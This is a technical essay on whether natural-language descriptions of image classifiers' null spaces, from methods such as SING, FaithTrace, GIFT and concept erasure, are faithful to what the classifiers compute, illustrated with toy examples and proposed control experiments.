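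Another control, using only ResNet50, would be to pick 24 dimensions at random from its null space, remove only the part of each feature vector that lies in them, and repeat with many random choices. An AS below 1 degree would mean that 24 dimensions of ResNet50's null space leak as little as DinoViT's whole null space. ResNet50 would still leave more class information unused in total, but only because it has more null directions, and the result would not be evidence that DINO training organises features better.

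A network with 768 features and no null space would have an IS of zero, because null removal would change nothing. It would therefore have no leakage by SING's standard, even if it used its features badly.

Many systems accept a prediction if its highest softmax probability exceeds a threshold. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, show that this leaves information in the features unused. The probability is a single number, so to a first approximation it doesn't respond to small changes along 767 independent directions of the 768-dimensional feature space. Shin and Kim built CANARY, a detector of wrong predictions that uses some of this information. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. It then measures how far the remainder lies from similar remainders in the predicted class, and combines this distance with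 the highest probability.

Across five networks, the combination ranked correct predictions above errors at least as well as the probability alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unfamiliar images. The improvement was often small. For two versions of the same transformer, AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, and the smaller gain was for the version whose probabilities already ranked errors better. These directions come from the data and not from W, so the result isn't direct evidence about null spaces, but it does connect unused information with mistakes. Yadid and colleagues don't test whether images with a large AS are misclassified more often. Such a test would show whether leakage does any practical harm.

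By October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a detailed criticism of SING's results. The demo offers translators for 13 classifiers, so other researchers could try the comparison with DenseNet-121 without fitting their own. Other research on null spaces is no longer limited to the head. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) extends Li and Short's definition to include transformations that preserve the output for only one particular input. The algorithm first finds a transformation that works approximately and then corrects it with Newton's method, using a few gradient evaluations. Applied to a whole classifier, such a search could find equivalences that arise in the earlier layers, even if the head discards no information.

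## Whether the descriptions are true of the classifier

Suppose that SING finds "desert" in the null component of a camel photograph. The algebra of the last layer doesn't guarantee that the classifier would give the same camel the same scores on a lawn, because replacing the desert can change the whole feature vector, including the part that the head uses. Yadid and colleagues did not edit any photographs to test whether the scores would change.

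### What a faithful description has to get right

A description of a classifier is faithful if it is true of what the classifier computes, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) presents LIME, which looks for a simple model that is "locally faithful" to a classifier, meaning it behaves like the classifier on inputs close to the one in question. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (2018) describes a system that aims only to produce informative text. The system names the evidence a picture lacks for some other class, and the paper warns that this text isn't meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning. Sammani and Deligiannis, in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, object to systems that learn to write explanations from annotated examples, because these learn to give the reasons annotators want.

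*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) counts an explanation of what drives a decision as highly faithful if moving the features in the direction it describes strongly raises the class logit. A description of something the classifier ignores is instead true if changing the named property leaves the logits unchanged. The absence of an effect is harder to demonstrate, because an experiment that fails for some other reason will also find none.

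A description of a null component could be taken to support three claims. The first is that the null component contains information about the background. SING's translator can provide evidence for this, subject to its errors. The second is that the null component doesn't affect the head's output, which is true by definition. The third and strongest is that the background doesn't affect the output of the whole classifier, so replacing it in a photograph would leave every logit unchanged. This doesn't follow from the first two claims, even if the null component records the background perfectly.

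### A background that still affects the score

Suppose a photograph shows an object of strength s against a background of strength b, and the classifier computes two features:

f = (s + 0.5b, b)

The head has a single row, (1, 0), so the logit is s + 0.5b. The null space consists of all multiples of (0, 1), and the null component is (0, b), which records the background exactly. Null removal deletes this component without changing the logit. But changing the background in the photograph changes both features. Each extra unit of b adds (0.5, 1) to f and 0.5 to the logit.

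To see what SING would report, suppose CLIP represents the photograph as the pair (s, b), where the vector for the object's name is (1, 0) and the vector for the background's name is (0, 1). A perfect linear translator recovers b from the second feature and s by subtracting half the second feature from the first. In the table, s = 2 and b = 2.

| Change | Feature vector | Logit | Translation (object, background) |
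|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 3 | (2, 2) |
| Null removal | (3, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) |
| Background removed from the photograph | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |

After null removal the translation contains no background, so SING would correctly attribute the background to the null component. But the translated object has also risen from 2 to 3, so the equivalent feature vector is that of a picture with a more prominent object and no background. The background does affect the logit, which stays the same because the stronger object makes up for the missing background.

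AS hints at this. Null removal turns the translation 45 degrees away from the background phrase and 45 degrees towards the object phrase. In a real network, the compensation could be spread over many phrases, including some nobody scored.

More generally, if editing a photograph changes its feature vector by Δ, the logits change by

WΔ = W Π_p Δ

The edit leaves the classifier's output unchanged only if all of Δ lies in the null space, which includes the case where the edit doesn't change the features and Δ is zero. Finding part of Δ there is not enough. ResNet50's null space takes up about half the feature dimensions, so almost any edit would produce a Δ that lies partly in it.

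The inference from the head to the classifier would be sound if the row-space part of the feature vector contained no information about the background. One could check this by training a separate model to predict the background from Π_p f alone. In the example, the row-space feature s + 0.5b has a correlation of 0.45 with b if s and b are independent and equally variable, so the model would partly succeed, showing that the row-space part does contain information about the background. The check needs photographs in which objects and backgrounds vary independently, because otherwise the model could use the presence of a camel to predict a desert background.

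### Why a low Attribute Score is no proof of reliance

The small AS for "desert" also doesn't show that DinoViT uses deserts to recognise camels, because a low AS is also expected when a network discards something early. If the layers below the head have already discarded the background, so that f = (s, 0) whatever b is, then the AS for the background phrase and the background's effect on the logit are both exactly zero.

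Even if the information reaches the row space, a particular class may not use it. Take the features (s, b) and a head with the row (1, 0) for "camel" and the row (0, 1) for "sandbar". This head has no null space, so every phrase has an AS of zero. Changing the background nevertheless leaves the camel's logit untouched and moves only the sandbar's. (The camel's probability would still fall as the sandbar's logit rises, so the answer also depends on which output one means.)

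These examples weaken several of the paper's broader claims. Yadid and colleagues write that SING can measure "how much a specific concept is ignored by the model" and that it can discover spurious correlations and assess their contribution. They also say DinoViT leaks little class information while allowing broad invariance to properties such as background or colour. But across classes they measured only IS and the AS for the class name, and neither angle shows whether the rest of the movement is in background or colour. Even if phrases for backgrounds had moved a lot, the classifier could still have been using backgrounds through its row space.

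They also write that DinoViT's head treats some spurious attributes as invariants. This claim is too strong even for the head alone, because in the two-feature example the head ignores one copy of the background and uses the other.

### What SING can say about the head

SING is easier to defend as a diagnostic of the last layer. The logits are exactly equal, and establishing this requires no causal assumptions. Editing a photograph tests the whole network, so if the output doesn't change, the test can't show where the information was lost. SING can show that a property reached the last layer and that at least one copy of it there doesn't affect the logits.

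Where a property is lost affects whether it can be repaired. A new head could use a property that survives in the null component without any retraining of the layers below, but it cannot recover one that those layers have discarded. Yadid and colleagues propose two such repairs, fine-tuning the network on altered images chosen to keep AS small for essential concepts, and adjusting the head's matrix directly so that useful information moves from the null space to the row space.

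However, there is a reason to doubt that a new head would help much with the original classes. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss with respect to W, with weight decay λ:

Σ_i (p_i − y_i) f_iᵀ + λW = 0

Here p_i and y_i are the predicted probabilities and the true label for training image i. Multiplying by Π_n on the right removes the last term, because W Π_n = 0:

Σ_i (p_i − y_i)(Π_n f_i)ᵀ = 0

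At the minimum of the training loss, the classifier's errors on the training images are therefore uncorrelated with the null components. For fixed features, every local minimum of this loss is global, so no other linear head would have a lower training loss under the same weight decay. Any class information in the null component must then duplicate what the row space provides, help only on new images, or require a non-linear head. This result is approximate because real training stops short of the exact minimum and alters the images as it goes. It suggests that the null component is more useful for other tasks, such as detecting unfamiliar images, than for correcting the classifier's errors on familiar ones.

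The claim that the original head doesn't use some of the useful information in the features is easy to test. One head could be trained on the row-space part of the features and another on the whole feature vector, and the two compared on new images, including drawings and unusual settings. A clear advantage for the whole vector would support the claim.

### Testing phrases on the head

SING's steering method uses the gradient g, the direction in feature space that brings the translation closer to a phrase fastest. Yamauchi and colleagues use the same gradient in their method, FaithTrace, but for the opposite purpose. For a linear head, a phrase's influence on class k is

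w_k · g / ‖g‖

Since w_k lies in the row space, only the row-space part of g, Π_p g, contributes to the numerator. SING's steering keeps only the null-space part, Π_n g. Both parts can be large for the same phrase, so a concept found in the null space may also affect the score.

Language models supplied 130 candidate phrases for each photograph, and FaithTrace chose those with the highest influence. Yamauchi and colleagues compared FaithTrace with a random choice from the same list and with Moayeri and colleagues' approach, which picks the phrase closest to the translated feature vector. They also compared it with TEXTER (*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, 2025), which translates only the features that matter most to the decision. In that paper's motivating example, translating the whole feature vector gave "cushions", a prominent but irrelevant part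 of the scene.

The table shows the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet photographs for which moving the features towards the chosen phrase lowered the logit of the predicted class.

| Network | Random phrase | Closest phrase | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0 | 43.8 | 30.9 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 39.0 | 25.4 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50 with DINO | 76.7 | 35.4 | 29.9 | 2.3 |
| ViT | 62.1 | 42.1 | 27.4 | 0.7 |
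| ViT-S/8 with DINO | 78.7 | 48.7 | 62.5 | 4.2 |

The phrase that best fits the translation points in the wrong direction in 35 to 49 percent of cases, which is a strong reason for caution about any method that relies on closeness in CLIP's space. FaithTrace's own low figures are weak evidence in its favor, because it selects phrases by the same quantity that the table reports.

In the random column, moving towards a phrase usually lowered the logit of the predicted class, even though the language models wrote the phrases to suit that class. The modality gap may explain this. CLIP's text vectors lie in a region of their own, so the gradients towards different phrases share a component pointing to that region, which could lower the logit whatever the phrase means. Subtracting the average influence of many unrelated phrases would show how much of the effect comes from the phrase itself.

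Influence can even have the wrong sign. In the two-feature example, the gradient towards the background phrase at f = (3, 2) points along (−2, 3), so a step of length 1 lowers the logit by 0.55, but adding background to the photograph raises it. The signs differ because the cosine compares directions. The fastest way to turn the translation towards "background" is to both add background and remove some of the object, whereas an edit to the background alone leaves the object unchanged.

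Yamauchi and colleagues illustrate the method with a picture of a jay that a classifier mistook for a little blue heron. FaithTrace selected "wetland habitat", and most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands. This is consistent with a background bias, but they don't report moving the jay to another setting to see whether the mistake disappears.

### Erasing concepts and mapping back

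Canizales and colleagues also test how the head responds to named concepts by erasing them in CLIP's space and translating the result back. In the two-feature example, this gives the right answer if both maps are exact. Erasing the background changes the translation from (2, 2) to (2, 0). The return map takes this to the features (2, 0), which are those of photographs without a background, and the head gives a logit of 2, as it does for the edited photograph.

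They look for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that suffices for the prediction, so the prediction stays the same when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if dropping any concept would stop it from being an explanation, so one image can have many explanations of different sizes.

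Strictly, a set of concepts is sufficient only if it preserves the original prediction whichever other concepts are present. With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, testing a set containing just one would require 2²⁹⁹ checks. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one, so they need only one check per set, with all the other concepts erased. The assumption could fail if a restored concept were evidence for another class, though they report evidence that it holds.

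Some explanations consist of background words. "Harbour" was sufficient for some ship photographs and "forest" for some deer, which suggests that the heads can recognise these classes partly by their surroundings. However, if CLIP's vectors have 512 numbers and there are 300 concept vectors, erasure by orthogonal projection leaves at least 212 dimensions unchanged. "Harbour" is therefore sufficient only together with whatever those dimensions contain.

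A single image can also have many explanations. For photographs that a ResNet18 correctly classified as cars, the most thorough search found an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per image with orthogonal projection, and 56 and 167 with two other erasure methods. Canizales and colleagues therefore count which explanations recur across many images and check whether the most common ones also appear in a separate half of the images. This guards against quirks of single photographs, but it would not catch a mistake in either map, because the mistake would also recur across images.

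### When an ignored direction appears to matter

Interventions on features can go wrong in another way, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, discovered in language models. They studied activation patching, in which researchers run a model on input A, store some of its activations, and insert them while it runs on input B. If the output changes to match A, the inserted activations seem to carry the relevant information. A finer version replaces only the value along one direction v of length 1:

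patched b = b + (v · a − v · b) v

Here a and b are the activations for the two inputs. Suppose n is a null direction whose value differs between A and B by δ. Suppose also that d is a dormant direction at right angles to n. It would change the output, but it has the same value for both inputs. Patching along n has no effect because later layers ignore it, and patching along d has no effect because there is no difference to transfer. Now patch along v = (n + d)/√2. The difference v · a − v · b is δ/√2, so the activations change by

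(δ/√2) v = (δ/2)(n + d)

The patch moves half of the difference in the null direction into the dormant direction, which changes the output. If activations are written as (n, d), where n is the null component and d the dormant one, patching from (4, 0) into (0, 0) gives (2, 2), although neither input activates d.

For an image classifier, n could record whether a camel stands in a desert, and d could be a row-space direction that raises the camel logit but doesn't vary with the scenery. A search for a direction that makes lawn photographs score like desert ones might find the mixture v. The head would then appear to rely on the desert, when the intervention itself had connected the desert information to the logit.

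Makelov and colleagues found such directions in two tasks, one about names in a sentence and one about factual recall. In the names task, gradient descent found a direction that seemed to encode a name's position, in a layer that earlier work considered nearly irrelevant to the task. They expect the problem to be common, because the matrix that follows these layers has a large null space, much like a classifier's head. Alternatively, n + d and n − d may both carry the information but push the output in opposite directions. Their effects would then normally cancel, but not when only one of them is patched. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that so many layers contain such pairs.

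SING's null removal can't produce this illusion, because it stays within the null space and so never changes a logit. Methods that combine a concept direction with a change in the logits can. A simple safeguard is to delete the null part of the direction and patch along what remains. In the camel example, only d would remain. Since d has the same value in both photographs, the patch would do nothing, and the apparent reliance on deserts would vanish. Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching altogether, since they also describe a direction that passed further checks of its role in the model.

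### Changing the property in the image

Editing images avoids the question of whether a feature vector could occur, provided that the edited images look natural. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, use edits to check descriptions of a classifier's rules. Their method has five stages:

1. A generator makes small, meaningful changes to many images until the classifier's decision flips.
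2. A vision-language model describes each change in words.
3. A language model looks for patterns in these descriptions and proposes rules, such as "class 1 means that a red object is present".
4. An editing model adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it, and the classifier judges the results.
5. Promising rules are combined and tested again.

The fourth stage gives each concept a causal concept effect. For N images and a classifier M that outputs 0 or 1, it is

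CaCE = |Σ_x [M(x with the concept) − M(x without it)]| / N

The first experiment used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on known rules, such as whether a scene contains a yellow rubber object. The true rule had the highest effect in 11 of the 12 cases. In the remaining case, the method proposed "red object" (43 percent) and "metal object" (12 percent) but missed the true rule, "red metal object", which scored 62 percent once the researchers combined the two. When they described each image separately instead of the changes, the method succeeded in only 4 cases.

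Because the rules were known, the measured effects can be compared with the 100 percent that a true rule would score with a perfect classifier and perfect edits. The 11 true rules that the method found scored between 24 and 72 percent. The lowest scores were for "metal object" and "rubber object", perhaps because many scenes contain several such objects and the editing model doesn't remove them all. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier ignores a feature.

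The next experiment, on a classifier that labelled faces as old or young, shows why correlation is a poor substitute. Directed information is the proportion by which knowing the classifier's decision reduces uncertainty about a concept. All values are percentages.

| Concept | Directed information | Causal concept effect |
|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9 | 6.5 |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1 | 3.0 |
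| Wrinkles around the eyes | 20.7 | 9.0 |
| Glasses | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Glasses, with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes | 65.6 | 26.8 |

Glasses had the largest effect of any single concept here, although three others were more closely associated with the decision. SING's angles are more like the values in the first column, because the translator learns which features and CLIP vectors occur together.

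GIFT would need some changes before it could test claims about what a classifier ignores. It skips the editing stage for weakly correlated concepts, such as "detailed background" in the face experiment, but these are the concepts such a test would need to edit. It also measures a concept's effect by averaging signed changes, so a background that raised the score in half the images and lowered it in the other half would appear to have no effect. And it records only the classifier's decisions, so it misses even large differences in the logits when the label stays the same. Averaging the absolute changes in the logits would fix the last two problems.

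One could test the claim that the classifier ignores a camel's setting by replacing the desert with a lawn in several hundred photographs. If the edits work, a second network trained to classify landscapes should give very different outputs for the original and edited versions. Repainting the scene could also alter the camel, so a comparison set should replace each desert with a different desert. The claim would be supported if the original classifier's logits changed no more for lawns than for new deserts.

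The same photographs could test the description itself. The change in each feature vector splits into a row-space part, which determines the change in the logits, and a null part, which one can translate into CLIP's space. If the null part moved from "desert" towards "lawn", SING's phrase would describe the null component correctly, whatever happened to the logits. Editing is also more precise than masking part of an image because, as Yamauchi and colleagues point out, masks for "snake body" and "scaly texture" would hide nearly the same pixels.

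### Planting a cue

Nobody knows in advance which cues an ordinary classifier uses, so it is hard to tell whether a surprising description is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data. Zablocki and colleagues tested GIFT on a classifier that predicted from street scenes whether a car could turn right. Earlier researchers had deliberately mislabelled its training data so that every scene with vehicles on the left was marked "cannot turn right".

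GIFT proposed 13 concepts and kept three after the first filter. "Dense traffic" had an effect of 51 percent, "dense traffic in left lane" 45 percent, and dense traffic close to the car 27 percent. GIFT found the planted cue but ranked it second. The higher score for traffic in general may come from the same cue, because an edit that fills a street with cars will usually put some in the left lane. Adding cars only to the other lanes would separate the two effects. Neither people nor language models suggested the left lane without starting from the flipped images. In an earlier study, 35 percent of the people who looked through flipped images without captions missed it. These figures come from the paper's first version, and Zablocki and colleagues published a revised one in 2026.

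*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) instead finds words by adjusting a text prompt until a diffusion model produces images that strongly activate the classifier. A planted cue that raises the score might well appear in these images. But a property that the classifier ignores could be present or absent without affecting the score, so this method is of little use for describing null spaces.

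A planted cue would make a demanding test for SING. One could train two copies of ResNet50 on photographs with a small coloured patch in the corner, whose colour would indicate the class for one copy and be random for the other. Changing the colour in test images would confirm that only the first network responds to it. Faithful descriptions should then show the colour confined to the null space only in the second network.

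The two-feature example suggests how SING could fail this test. Both networks might retain colour information in their null components, and AS for "a red patch" might be large in both. The test would need a patch large enough for CLIP to represent and several pairs of networks, since two training runs can differ by chance.

### Random removal and prediction

Some of the change SING measures may come from the size of the null component rather than its content. If Yadid and colleagues published AS and IS for the random steps they used to check the logits, readers could see whether null components change the translation in any distinctive way.

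A random vector is an easy control to beat, because real null components have their own typical directions. Exchanging the null components of two photographs would be a stricter one:

f′ = Π_p f_1 + Π_n f_2

The new vector has exactly the logits of the first photograph, and its null component comes from a real photograph. If f_1 comes from a photograph of a camel on a lawn and f_2 from one of a camel in a desert, the translation should move towards "desert". If exchanging null components between two lawn photographs moves it just as far in that direction, "desert" doesn't describe what distinguishes the desert photograph.

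An experiment could also test whether a description helps people predict the classifier's output. Participants would see pairs of original and edited photographs and judge which edits change the logits most. One group would first read SING's description of the class, a second would read a description of a different class, and a third would read nothing. Mertes and colleagues used a similar design when they asked people to predict how a classifier would label shoes.

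The choice of networks matters in such a study because most people probably expect a classifier to rely more on the animal than on the scenery. A description to that effect would appear to help them predict the classifier's behaviour without teaching them anything. Networks with planted cues would avoid this problem. If readers could correctly predict that one ResNet50 responds to the colour of a patch and that its twin does not, they must have learned it from the description.
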